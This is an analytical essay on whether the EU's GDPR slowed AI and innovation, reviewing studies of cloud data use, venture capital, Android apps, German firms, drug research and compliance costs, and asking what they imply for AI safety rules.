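# Whether privacy regulation slows AI, and what the evidence implies for safety rules

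## The claim and how it can be tested

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. It binds nearly everyone who handles such data, including hospitals, advertising firms and AI developers. AI developers train their systems on a great deal of material that people have produced or that describes them, such as posts, photographs, search histories and web pages that name people.

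Many politicians and executives believe that the GDPR has held back AI in Europe, and people often cite this as a reason to oppose AI safety rules. Their argument is roughly that privacy law made European AI less capable by limiting what developers could do, and that legal duties meant to prevent severe harm from AI, such as compulsory testing, would also reduce capability and let rivals without those duties pull ahead. Each step could be wrong independently of the other. The GDPR may not have made AI less capable, or it may have done so in a way that a testing duty would not, such as by cutting off data.

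The most influential version of the first step comes from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, whom the European Commission asked in September 2023 for a report on Europe's competitiveness. *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024) lists five regulatory barriers that stop young technology companies from growing, one of which is data law. Draghi wrote that limits on storing and processing data make compliance expensive and make it harder to assemble large training sets for AI. American companies build such sets privately, and China can pool data through central institutions. The passage is only a few sentences long, and Draghi cites no measurement of AI models in it. He was harsher in public. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, quoted him as saying "we are killing our companies" about the GDPR and the AI Act (the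 EU's 2024 law on AI) together. In a speech a year later, he asked for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR and a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Markeviciute, 2025, *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, Euronews).

Technology executives also draw lessons for safety rules from privacy law. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Ek, who then ran the music service Spotify, object to "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" and cite the GDPR as an example. Regulators had told Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta was withholding a model that could understand images. The following month both men signed an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024), with the heads of SAP, Ericsson, Klarna and other companies, along with a number of researchers.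 The signatories wanted data regulators to decide faster and to agree with one another, but did not ask for repeal of the GDPR.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford thinks the whole framing is wrong. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) instead attributes the American lead in technology to the ease of scaling up, deeper capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and flexible labour markets. Draghi's report is closer to this view than the quotations suggest, since Draghi also blames a fragmented single market, scarce venture capital and weak links between universities and business. Even a critic of the GDPR can doubt that the law explains most of the gap. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that holds the GDPR responsible for a retreat from data-driven innovation, argues that reforming it would not be enough.

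Most people in this dispute have a stake in it. Meta wants to train AI on European posts. On the other side, Klee (2026) denies in *Trust is a competitive advantage* that weaker data protection would strengthen European AI. Klee's company, Brighter AI, sells anonymisation software. So it makes sense to look first at what the law requires, and then at what researchers can measure.

### What the GDPR requires of people who build or use AI

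*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the law's starting point as a presumption that handling personal data is illegal without a sound basis. The GDPR lists six legal grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, the public interest, and legitimate interest. A company that wants to train a chatbot on billions of web pages can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so in practice it will try legitimate interest. This ground allows use without consent as long as the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest, and the company has to record how it weighed the two. Stricter rules cover data about health, religion, political opinions and a few other sensitive subjects, all of which are common on the web.

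An organisation needs more than a legal ground to use personal data. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that gathered data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, which matters to a social network or hospital that already holds useful training data. Under data minimisation, it may use only as much personal data as the purpose needs. This is in tension with the practice in AI of adding data for as long as performance keeps rising.

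People also have the right to see the data the company holds about them, correct it, object to its use and, in many cases, have it erased. Erasure is harder in a trained model than in a database because the model has no single record to delete. Organisations that use AI have duties too. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants by machine must take into account their right to object to decisions made by automated processing alone. Before risky processing, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the dangers to the people whose data it uses.

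For the most serious violations, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a survey of research on the law by the economist Garrett Johnson (2022), reports 1,279 public fines by September 2022, most of them €10,000 or less. The seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. The law also applies outside Europe, so a Canadian online shop that ships to EU customers has to comply.

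The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained most of the GDPR's duties, but few companies followed it because the penalties were trivial. As late as 2017, the French regulator could fine Facebook at most €150,000, as Hoofnagle and colleagues note. A study that compares Europe before and after 2018 therefore largely measures what happened when regulators gained the power to impose substantial penalties, not what happened when privacy law was introduced. The GDPR also doesn't limit how capable an AI system may be.

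### How a privacy law could slow AI, or help it

The simplest way privacy regulation could slow AI is by leaving developers with less data, because people refuse consent or the developer has no legal ground for using it. Regulation can also make data more expensive without making it scarcer, since a company must audit, encrypt and sometimes delete what it keeps. In a 2025 speech, Draghi put the increase for EU firms at about 20% relative to American ones.

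Compliance also has fixed costs. In one survey that Johnson cites, 74% of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on it, and a start-up can't spread that sum over billions in revenue as a large company can. Legal uncertainty may also lead a company to hold back from something that would have turned out to be lawful. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that this uncertainty hinders European AI, and it supports a proposed amendment that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a ground for AI training. Finally, a company may build its product but not offer it in Europe, as Meta did.

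These routes apply to safety rules to very different degrees. A requirement to test a model before release doesn't reduce the available training data, but it does add fixed costs, and it will also create uncertainty if legislators draft it vaguely.

Privacy regulation could also help AI. People who trust a service may use it more and share more with it, which is plausible but hard to observe. One EU-wide regulation can be clearer than separate national laws, though the GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities, an arrangement the open letter's signatories criticize. Hoofnagle and colleagues add that a company that has to take stock of its data may discover uses for it.

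A restriction can also push engineers toward methods that need less personal data, such as differential privacy, which guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change a model. Johnson summarises 2018 interviews with start-ups and lawyers that found both new demand for encryption and compliance software and founders who had abandoned products.

### Four outcomes

"Slowing AI" can mean holding back at least four things. *Capability* is what an AI system can do, measured by its performance on tasks. *Innovation* covers new products, firms, investment and inventions. *Output quality* is how accurate or useful a given system's results are for its users. *Availability* is whether people in a certain place can use an existing system.

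A law can change one of these without changing the others. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports a finding by the research organisation GovAI that companies delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language-model releases in Europe compared with the United States. (Markeviciute's name is also on the 2024 open letter.) Taken at face value, the figure shows a loss of availability. The models existed, and delaying them in Europe did not make them less capable elsewhere.

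Zuckerberg and Ek warn that AI models won't reflect European culture and languages, which concerns output quality for Europeans, and that Europeans won't get the newest products, which concerns availability. Neither warning is a claim that Meta's best model would be less capable overall, which is what the argument about rivals depends on. A country can lose start-ups or wait months for a chatbot without any change in who has the most capable models.

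### Two ways to estimate a law's effect

Researchers can't observe Europe without the GDPR, so they have to estimate what would have happened there, mostly with two methods. An invented example shows how each works. Suppose a region brings in a privacy law at the start of year 4, while countries A and B have none. The numbers are AI patents filed per year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (law applies) |
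|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the law | 40 | 50 | 60 | 63 |
| Country A | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Country B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| One third of A plus two thirds of B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in the group under the rule with the change in a similar group outside it. Between years 3 and 4 the region gained 3 patents and country A gained 20. The estimate is 3 − 20 = −17, so the law seems to have reduced the region's gain by 17 patents. Using country B as the comparison gives 3 − 5 = −2. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption looks implausible for either country, because before the law the region was gaining 10 patents a year, A 20 and B 5.

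*Synthetic control* builds a better comparison by weighting the other countries so that their combined history matches the region's before the law. In this example, one third of A plus two thirds of B matches it exactly, though real data never fit this neatly. In year 4 the mixture reaches 70 and the region reaches 63, so the estimated effect of the law is −7. The method assumes that the mixture would have kept matching the region without the law.

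Both methods give wrong estimates if the law also affects the comparison countries. Suppose companies in B copied the region's privacy rules, and B filed 45 patents when it would otherwise have filed 48. The true stand-in is then 72 and the true loss is 9, but the study reports a loss of 7.

### Why the GDPR is hard to evaluate

The GDPR began to apply across the EU on a single day, so researchers can't compare countries that adopted it early with countries that adopted it late. The effects of anything else that hit Europe in particular after May 2018 are hard to separate from the effects of the law. This is an obvious worry for studies that include the 2022 energy-price shock.

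The law's effects also have no clear start date. Companies had two years' notice, and some changed their practices before the deadline, which makes the periods before and after it look too similar. In surveys, most firms admitted that they did not yet comply when the deadline arrived. Johnson reports that websites cut back on outside tracking tools in May 2018 but were using as many as before within a few months. Regulators did not fine that industry until the end of 2020.

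European privacy rules also affect firms abroad. Some must comply because they serve Europeans, and others apply European standards everywhere because running one system is cheaper, a pattern Bradford named the Brussels effect. If American firms also cut back, comparing Europe with the United States understates the harm. If investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison counts that money twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. Some researchers get around these problems by comparing European firms that depend more on data with those that depend on it less, or industries that sell more to the EU with those that sell less.

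The law also changes what researchers can see. After the GDPR took effect, the visits and sales that websites recorded through Adobe's analytics service fell by about 12%. Some of that drop may be lost business, but some of it is people who refused tracking and kept shopping as before without being recorded.

The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, reviewed many of these problems for a conference of economists in May 2025. CNIL's *GDPR: What Economic Impact?* (2025) adds that some effects researchers attribute to the GDPR may come from big private companies acting in its name. It cites a well-known study of Android apps that, in CNIL's view, actually measured decisions by Google's app store. CNIL also complains, fairly, that economists count firms' costs but seldom the benefits to firms or individuals.

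But CNIL enforces the GDPR, and a couple of its arguments are too convenient. Weak enforcement and high compliance costs can exist in the same country at the same time, though CNIL says they can't, because a firm that fears a fine may spend a lot on lawyers and consultants and still fall short of the rules. CNIL also argues that the Brussels effect leaves European firms at no disadvantage, because foreign competitors face the same law. That is true of competitors that sell to Europeans, but not of a laboratory in China or the United States that trains on its own population's data and sells at home.

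CNIL's point about scope matters most for AI. Most of the studies look at online services, especially advertising, where firms depend on personal data and the law has the greatest effect. CNIL warns that applying those results to other industries will overstate the costs. A language model trained mostly on public text is very different from an advertising network that tracks shoppers, so the GDPR's effect on advertising is weak evidence of its effect on language models.

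## What the GDPR did to the cost of data: evidence from cloud computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of how firms changed their use of data, covers manufacturers, shops and banks as well as software companies. CNIL's warning that most research covers only online services therefore doesn't apply to it. The study uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider, which rents out storage and computing power over the internet. For each customer, the records include the gigabytes stored every month and the core-hours of computing bought (eight processor cores running for five hours make 40 core-hours). The paper, last revised in February 2026, doesn't name the provider. One of its authors works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

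The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare about 16,300 European firms with 16,400 American ones. Before the GDPR, each firm used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States. The researchers let trends differ by industry and by how heavily a firm used the cloud before the law, so they in effect compared small European software firms with small American ones. The main sample ends in March 2020 to avoid distortion from the pandemic.

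In the first year of the GDPR, European firms stored 12.9% less data than the American trend implied, and in the second year 25.7% less. Their computing was 7.8% and then 15.4% below the American trend for computing. These figures are differences in logarithms, so the exact second-year gaps are nearer 23% and 14%. Before the law, the two groups had followed similar trends. The gaps are relative, so European firms may well have stored more data every year but added it more slowly than American firms.

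The fall in computing is the more surprising result, since the GDPR mainly regulates personal data. If firms had only deleted unused files, their computing would not have fallen.

The results could be misleading if firms moved their data somewhere the provider couldn't see, such as a rival's cloud or their own servers. The results barely change when the sample includes only firms that appear to use a single cloud provider, but this check is weak because the market data behind it correctly identified only 65% of the provider's customers. Two other checks are better. Start-ups, which seldom own servers, reacted much as other firms did, and after the law European firms were less likely than American ones to leave the provider.

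### How easily computing replaces data

A 26% fall in storage isn't a cost. A firm that gives up data it hardly needed loses very little, so the authors had to model what firms do with data. In their model, a firm combines computation (C) and data (D) into "information", which it then uses alongside labour, machines and everything else:

I = (ωC^ρ + αD^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ω is how productively the firm uses computation, α is the weight on data, and ρ determines how well one input can substitute for the other. Economists usually express this substitutability as the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of computation to data rises when data becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation. The firm needs the two in fixed proportions when σ is zero, like cars and steering wheels, and can use them almost interchangeably when σ is very high.

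Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between data and computation from changes in the provider's list prices, which differ between data centres and which no single customer is likely to influence. Their estimates were 0.44 for software firms, 0.41 for other service firms and 0.32 for manufacturers. If data becomes 10% more expensive, a software firm raises its ratio of computation to data by only about 4%. Data and computation are therefore strong complements, so a firm that has less of one gets less out of the other.

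The authors then treat the GDPR as a hidden surcharge on data. If the cloud price of data is p, a European firm after May 2018 behaves as though the price were (1 + λ)p. The surcharge λ stands for the costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds, such as security, liability for breaches and answering people who want their data corrected or erased. In one survey the authors cite, 64% of companies handled such requests entirely by hand.

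The estimate of λ, the surcharge that the GDPR effectively adds to the cost of data, comes from the part of the shift toward computation that neither cloud prices nor the trend among American firms explains. It depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between computation and data. Suppose a software firm's ratio of computation to data rises by 11.5% more than prices and trends would predict. With an elasticity of 0.44, a 28% surcharge would produce that shift, because 1.28 to the power 0.44 is about 1.115. With an elasticity of 2, a surcharge of less than 6% would be enough.

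The average surcharge is 22.4%. It is 28.1% for software, 20.3% for services and 15.3% for manufacturing. The smallest fifth of firms face a surcharge of 29%, compared with 14% for the largest fifth. The estimated surcharge is negative for about 15% of firms, which the authors attribute to noise.

The method's weak point is its assumption that, without the GDPR, European industries would have followed the American trend in how productively they use computation. If European firms moved to computing-heavy methods after 2018 for some unrelated reason, the model counts the shift as a cost of the GDPR.

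### From 22% to less than 1%

Data accounts for 23% of what the average firm spends on producing information, and computation for the other 77%. A 22.4% increase in the cost of data would therefore make information about 5.2% more expensive. The paper's estimate is lower, at 3.9%.

Most of the gap comes from averaging. The study's 4.2% comes from multiplying each firm's data share by its surcharge, then averaging the results. Multiplying the average share by the average surcharge gives the same figure only if shares and surcharges are unrelated. For example, consider two hypothetical firms, one with a data share of 32% of information costs and a surcharge of 11.8%, the other with a share of 14% and a surcharge of 33%. Their average share is 23% and their average surcharge is 22.4%, as in the study, but their information costs rise by 3.8% and 4.6%, an average of 4.2%. The study's numbers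 therefore suggest that the largest surcharges fell on firms for which data was a smaller part of information costs.

The remaining 0.3 percentage points come from firms shifting their mix from data towards computation. This saves them only a little because the elasticity of substitution between the two is so low.

Information is a small part of most firms' spending. It makes up about 11.8% of spending for software firms, so a 5.32% rise in its cost adds roughly 0.118 × 5.32% = 0.63% to their total. The increase is 0.62% if firms replace some information with other inputs.

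| | Software | Other services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between data and computation | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of information | 5.32% | 3.28% | 2.47% |
| Information as a share of spending | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total variable cost | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Range of estimates for that rise | 0.29–1.57% | 0.08–0.26% | 0.02–0.17% |

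The last steps are rougher than the first, and the authors call them back-of-the-envelope calculations. The spending shares come from market research and industry surveys, and range from 7% to 25% for software. The elasticity between information and other inputs comes from a study of French firms between 1995 and 2007. Still, even the highest resulting estimate for software is under 2%.

The authors estimate that the GDPR costs the three industries €18.1 billion a year, of which €12.5 billion falls on services because that sector is so large. The estimate applies the cost increases to each industry's whole contribution to GDP, so it assumes that firms outside the cloud face the same increases as firms in it.

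### Why a small cost can go with a real loss of innovation

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only variable costs, which rise with the amount of data, and not fixed costs such as hiring a data-protection officer or building a compliance system. They also exclude multinationals, which can move data between continents, and don't measure effects on innovation or the benefits people get from privacy. The results therefore don't show the GDPR's full cost or whether it was worth having.

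The cost increase is also too small to explain the 15% cut in computing. By the authors' formula, holding output fixed, a 5.32% rise in the cost of information should make a software firm use about 4% less of it. For manufacturers the predicted fall is less than half a percent, but their computing fell by 32%. The authors point out that manufacturers spend little on information, which makes it easier to cut. But the elasticity they borrow for manufacturing is the lowest of the three, and a low elasticity makes cutting harder. They say their model explains the ratio of computation to data, not the level of either, so the mismatch doesn't mean the 22.4% is wrong. It does suggest that something besides the variable cost of data led firms to cut back.

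One possible loss from the GDPR is the projects that firms gave up. Suppose a retailer is considering five new uses of its customer data. Each would cost €200,000 and should bring in €230,000. Under the GDPR, each also needs an impact assessment and legal advice, which together cost €40,000. Each project would now lose €10,000, so the retailer drops all five. Its production costs haven't risen, because it never paid for the assessments. A study of its cloud bills would show less storage and computing than at a similar American retailer, but a study of its costs would show almost no effect, even though five products were never launched.

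The main sample also includes only firms that used the provider throughout a year that began two years before the GDPR. It therefore leaves out companies founded later, such as in 2019, and those that never started because their founders gave up on the idea. Other data would be needed to show whether the law led founders to give up.

Mohades and Savona (2025) studied research spending directly in *Uncertainty and Investments in Data and R&D*, a working paper from Luiss university in Rome. They theorize that a firm with better data can predict its market better and can therefore take more risk in research. Their data come from a Bank of Italy survey of about 12,000 firms with at least 20 employees, covering 2002 to 2024.

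Research also generates data, so a correlation between data spending and research wouldn't show which causes which. Mohades and Savona therefore used the GDPR as an *instrument*, an outside event that changes data spending and affects research only through that change. They compared data-intensive sectors after 2016, when the EU adopted the law, with other sectors.

They found that the GDPR raised spending on data in data-intensive sectors by about 5% of the average, and that this extra spending led to more research spending in the same year. They also found that data and research were complements in productivity. Research spending alone went with lower output per worker in the short run, but the effect was positive at firms that also invested heavily in data.

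This need not contradict the cloud study, because a firm can spend more on data while storing less of it, particularly if the money goes on compliance software. That possibility is hard to rule out because the survey asks for total spending on "software & databases and mineral explorations". Mohades and Savona treat energy and extraction as one of four data-intensive sector groups, so an energy company's spending on gas exploration could count as investment in data.

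The effect on research is also fragile. It disappears when the regression controls for how much of a firm's investment goes into high technology, although that control also shrinks the sample from about 14,000 observations to 5,200. Dating the law from 2018, when it began to apply, cuts the estimate roughly in half and makes its statistical significance borderline. The GDPR could also have affected research in other ways, for example by taking up managers' time, in which case it isn't a valid instrument. Italy was also offering tax incentives for new technology during these years.

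The simple correlation between data spending and research spending is much smaller, but it remains after adding the high-technology control. It is reasonable to believe that firms with more data do more research. If so, a law that left firms with less data could reduce research by more than its effect on production costs would suggest. The Italian paper is poor evidence that the GDPR did this, because data spending rose in its own estimates.

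### What this means for AI developers

Draghi's figure of about 20% for the rise in the cost of data is very close to the cloud estimate. In his speech, published by geopolitique.eu as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), it comes just after a complaint about legal uncertainty over the "vast amounts of public web data" that AI training requires. But if this study is his source, the figure measures the rise in ordinary firms' effective cost of keeping their own files between 2018 and 2021, not the cost of web data, and he left out the study's finding that this raised production costs by less than 1%.

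The study's firms are also a poor stand-in for AI developers. The records cover hours on ordinary processors, not on the specialised chips that train large models, and end before ChatGPT existed. The study's design would also exclude the largest developers, because they operate on both sides of the Atlantic.

The same basic arithmetic applies to AI developers, for whom computation is also a very large cost. The larger its share of spending, the less a surcharge on data matters. If data made up 5% of a developer's combined spending on data and computation, a 22.4% surcharge on data would raise that spending by about 1.1%.

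If the law puts some data out of reach altogether, its effect is no longer like a surcharge, and low elasticity makes things worse because a developer can't easily make up for missing data with more chips. The model gives a rough estimate. With an elasticity of 0.4 and a data share of 23%, close to the study's averages, a firm that loses half its data needs about 70% more computation to produce the same information. A firm that loses more than about 62% of its data can't produce as much information as before with any amount of computation.

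Those numbers are a poor forecast for language models. They rest on the assumption that training a model works like running a manufacturer's or a retailer's databases, and a developer may be able to use computation to generate new training data, which the firms in the cloud study had little reason to do. But the numbers show why the same law could be trivial for a company that pays a little more to store its data and serious for one that loses access to it.

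The cloud study leaves out fixed costs, such as the cost of testing a model, so its 0.62% figure for software firms is a poor guide to how much a safety rule would slow a developer.

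## Start-ups, apps and venture capital after the GDPR

Cloud bills don't cover companies that were never founded, so other researchers have counted investment deals, apps and new products. Most of the evidence that the GDPR hurt innovation comes from their work. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review from February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the law does significant harm to innovation in Europe. They write that they had expected modest effects at most and had planned to call the review "Much Ado about Little?" Some of the studies they reviewed are much weaker than their headline numbers suggest, but a few are hard to dismiss.

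### Venture capital

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. According to the blog Silicon Continent, they found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States and by 34.2% relative to the rest of the world. The fall relative to the United States was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied heavily on data. Martin and von Grafenstein, who also draw on two follow-up papers, put the overall fall at 22–25% and add that the average deal shrank by up to 33.8%.

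These are relative falls. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, but more slowly than the comparison implied it should have.

A fall in deals could mean that Europe had fewer good start-ups or that investors stayed away. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared deals led by American and European investors. They used about 98,000 financing rounds from 2014 to 2019, counted by month in 24 EU countries, the 50 American states and Washington, DC. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that American investors led 20.63% fewer deals in EU ventures after May 2018, and that the money in those deals fell by 13.15%. Deals led by European investors fell by 12.98% and the money in them by 4.50%, but neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. American and European investors also became about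 37% more likely to back a venture together, mostly because Americans joined deals that a European led.

American-led deals are less than a quarter of the European total, though. The average EU country in the sample had 6.52 deals a month, and Americans led 1.49 of them. A 20.63% fall in American-led deals is therefore a loss of about 0.3 deals a month, or roughly 5% of the total. The loss looks somewhat larger in money, at about 7%, because American-led rounds brought in slightly more than half of the capital and that money fell by 13.15%. These estimates are rough because the averages cover all six years.

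American investors also did more deals at home after the GDPR, so the comparison may count some money twice, as a loss to Europe and a gain to America. This distortion is probably small. Americans led about 320 deals a month in American ventures and about 36 in European ones. Even if every lost European deal had gone to an American start-up, the American total would have risen by only about 2%.

The law's single start date is a more serious problem. The regression treats the 24 countries as separate cases, but anything else that put American investors off Europe in 2018 or 2019 would have produced the same pattern. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) addressed this in a revised version of the paper, under the same title, with a *triple-difference* design, which compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both continents.

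For example, suppose that deals fell by 25% in Europe's data-heavy industries and 10% in its other industries, while in America they fell by 2% in data-heavy industries and 5% in others. Data-heavy industries did 15 points worse than other industries in Europe but 3 points better in America, so the estimated effect is −18 points. Anything that hurt all European industries equally cancels out, as does anything that hurt data-heavy industries equally on both continents.

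In the European industries most exposed to the GDPR, Jin and colleagues estimated a relative fall of 19.2% in funding rounds with American investors but no European ones. Established American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone.

This pattern is hard to explain without the GDPR. But the 19.2% applies to one kind of deal in some industries, so the effect on European venture capital as a whole is probably much smaller. The data also stop in December 2019, 19 months after the law began to apply. Investors who were only waiting to see how regulators would behave may have come back later.

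### Android apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) reports the most dramatic numbers in this field. It found that about a third of the apps on Google Play, the main store for Android phones, disappeared after the GDPR and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Apps usually reach users in Europe and elsewhere at once, so it is hard to find apps that the law did not affect. These figures therefore come from comparing the store before and after the GDPR.

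This means that other changes in the store around 2018 could have distorted the study's results. There is good support for CNIL's objection that the study measured Google's decisions. Martin and von Grafenstein report that Kollnig and Binns (2022) pointed out that Google had changed its review process for reasons unrelated to privacy and was purging low-quality apps. Apple's store had no comparable wave of exits. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of app revenue on Google Play, so it would be odd for so many developers to abandon the whole store over a European law.

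The lost apps may also have been less popular than average, though far from worthless. Silicon Continent reports that apps launched after the GDPR had about a quarter more users on average than earlier ones. If 100 new apps used to attract 100 users each, or 10,000 in total, half as many apps with 125 users each would attract 6,250, a fall of 37.5%. If the surviving apps would have had the same number of users without the GDPR, the 50 missing apps would have had about 75 users each.

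This calculation doesn't explain why the apps disappeared. If Google's purge and stricter reviews account for most of the missing apps, the GDPR didn't cause the loss of most of those users. The app study's result is the weakest of the well-known ones, and it shouldn't count for much in an argument about AI.

### From new products to copied ones

Innovation also happens inside established companies. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2022) uses a yearly survey of German firms, with 28,761 observations of 6,349 firms from 2011 to 2020. In the 2019 survey, 35.0% of firms said data-protection rules had hindered innovation and 4.7% said the rules had helped it.

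The researchers then compared the change in these firms' sales with the change at firms that reported no effect. They separated *radical* innovations, which are new to the whole market, from *incremental* ones, which are new only to the firm and often imitations. Among firms that reported obstacles, the share of sales from radical innovations fell by 0.6 percentage points and the share from incremental ones rose by 0.9 points.

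Radical innovations made up only about 1.6% of sales at the average firm, so a fall of 0.6 points is more than a third of the total. For firms under 16 years old, the fall was 2.3 points. Firms older than 30 years saw no fall in radical innovation, and the share of their sales from incremental innovations rose by 2.3 points. Blind and colleagues conclude that the law pushed firms towards safer changes to existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of these innovations were existing products that firms had altered to comply with the law, and that customers wouldn't pay more for them.

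The main weakness is that firms placed themselves in the affected group. Firms that were actively innovating reported obstacles about twice as often as those that weren't (43.1% against 21.0%), so the study may partly compare innovative firms with others. The result also weakens when split in two. The researchers found no significant fall in the likelihood that a firm with obstacles introduced a radical innovation, or in sales among firms that did introduce one. The data cover one country for three years, and a radical product begun in 2018 might not have reached the market by 2020.

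### Drug research

The largest estimated fall is in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where companies depend on patients' health data. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) compared firms based in places that adopted strict privacy laws (the EU and its close neighbours, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea) with firms based elsewhere, using data on 390 firms from 2013 to 2023. The study estimated that four years after the law, research spending at the regulated firms was about 39% lower than it would otherwise have been.

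| Years after the law | All firms | Small and mid-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8% | +22% | −4% |
| 1 | −10% | −4% | −16% |
| 2 | +2% | +6% | −2% |
| 3 | −24% | −46% | −5% |
| 4 | −39% | −50% | −28% |

None of the estimates in the first three rows is statistically significant. By year four, the fall was largest for firms without foreign affiliates, at 63%, compared with 27% for multinationals. Koski found no such fall in industries that use little personal data, such as food and cars, so a general European slump can't explain the result.

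The timing still complicates the result, because years three and four of the GDPR were 2021 and 2022. Koski suggests that a July 2020 ruling, in which the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, may have amplified the effect. That is plausible, since international drug trials need to move patients' data. But the pandemic was also changing what drug companies spent money on, and it may not have affected Europe and America equally.

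The other countries don't help to settle this, because South Korea's law dates from 2020 and Japan's from 2022, and neither had reached year four when the data ended. The 39% figure therefore comes entirely from Europe. Since 90.4% of the comparison firms are American, it in effect compares the European and American drug industries during a pandemic.

Koski's background figures also make the estimate look too large. Between 2010 and 2022, spending on drug research grew by 68% in Europe and by 85% in the United States, so European spending ended up about 9% lower than if it had grown at the American rate. A 28% cut at large companies, which do most of the spending, is hard to reconcile with that gap. However, the totals count research by location, while Koski counts it by headquarters. Koski's method also gives a small biotechnology firm as much weight as a large company, so it describes the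 typical firm better than the industry's total.

Researchers report serious trouble. One Nordic medical consortium wrote that it "spent more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities", according to Martin and von Grafenstein. But a study of Finnish research with medical registries found that a national law had reduced such research and the GDPR had not. The GDPR has likely hindered medical research somewhat, but the 39% estimate is probably too high.

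### The evidence closest to AI

Bessen, Impink, Reichensperger and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (2020) and reported that the GDPR had led start-ups to delete data and divert resources to compliance. This is the closest evidence to a direct measure of the effect on AI developers, and it fits the idea that small companies lose both data and engineers' time. But the companies may have deleted records they never used for training, and a survey about business practices can't show whether products got worse.

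Larger German surveys had similar results. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, found in 2024 that 52% of companies thought the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% in its previous surveys. About half of those companies said the GDPR made it harder to train models with enough data, although 44% also said it provided legal certainty. The economic research institute ZEW found that 24% of firms in Germany's information economy felt hindered in 2024, up from 13% in 2020. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so their answers mainly concern adoption.

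Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found the opposite among large American financial companies. Those with more European business had invested more in machine learning and launched more AI products that raised revenue. Cao and Kretschmer argue that the GDPR forced companies to put their data in order, which they needed to do for AI anyway. The sample was only 11 companies, all of them rich and free to apply looser American rules at home, so Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that typical European firms gained in the same way.

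### Who can afford to comply

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) gives the clearest evidence on what kind of cost the GDPR imposes. Frey and Presidente used accounts from 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020, and measured how much each industry in each country sold to EU consumers. Their main sample excludes EU firms so that they could control for the state of the European economy, but adding them gave similar results.

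One study found that the GDPR had no significant effect on profits or sales across all industries. Among technology firms, profits fell by 2.1% for each standard deviation of exposure to EU consumers, while sales did not change. One-off expenses rose by about a fifth, and ordinary operating costs stayed flat. This suggests that profits fell because firms spent money on lawyers and new systems, rather than because they lost customers.

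The fall in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019, which Frey and Presidente take as a sign that the cost was temporary. But their sample has about half as many observations in 2019 as in earlier years and almost none in 2020, so the effect may have continued undetected.

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, put the initial cost of compliance at $550,000 for smaller companies and at an average of $15.8 million for the 500 largest American companies. That is 5.5% of yearly revenue for a smaller company with revenue of $10 million, and less than 0.1% for a large one with revenue of $20 billion.

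Decarolis and Firullo published their report with the law firm Clifford Chance, and Amazon paid for it. The industry experts they interviewed said the heaviest burden was the continuing work of interpreting the law, more than the technology. The report needs some care because it credits Frey and Presidente with finding an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales, which doesn't match Frey and Presidente's published paper. Blind and colleagues attribute the same figures to a 2022 paper by Chen and others.

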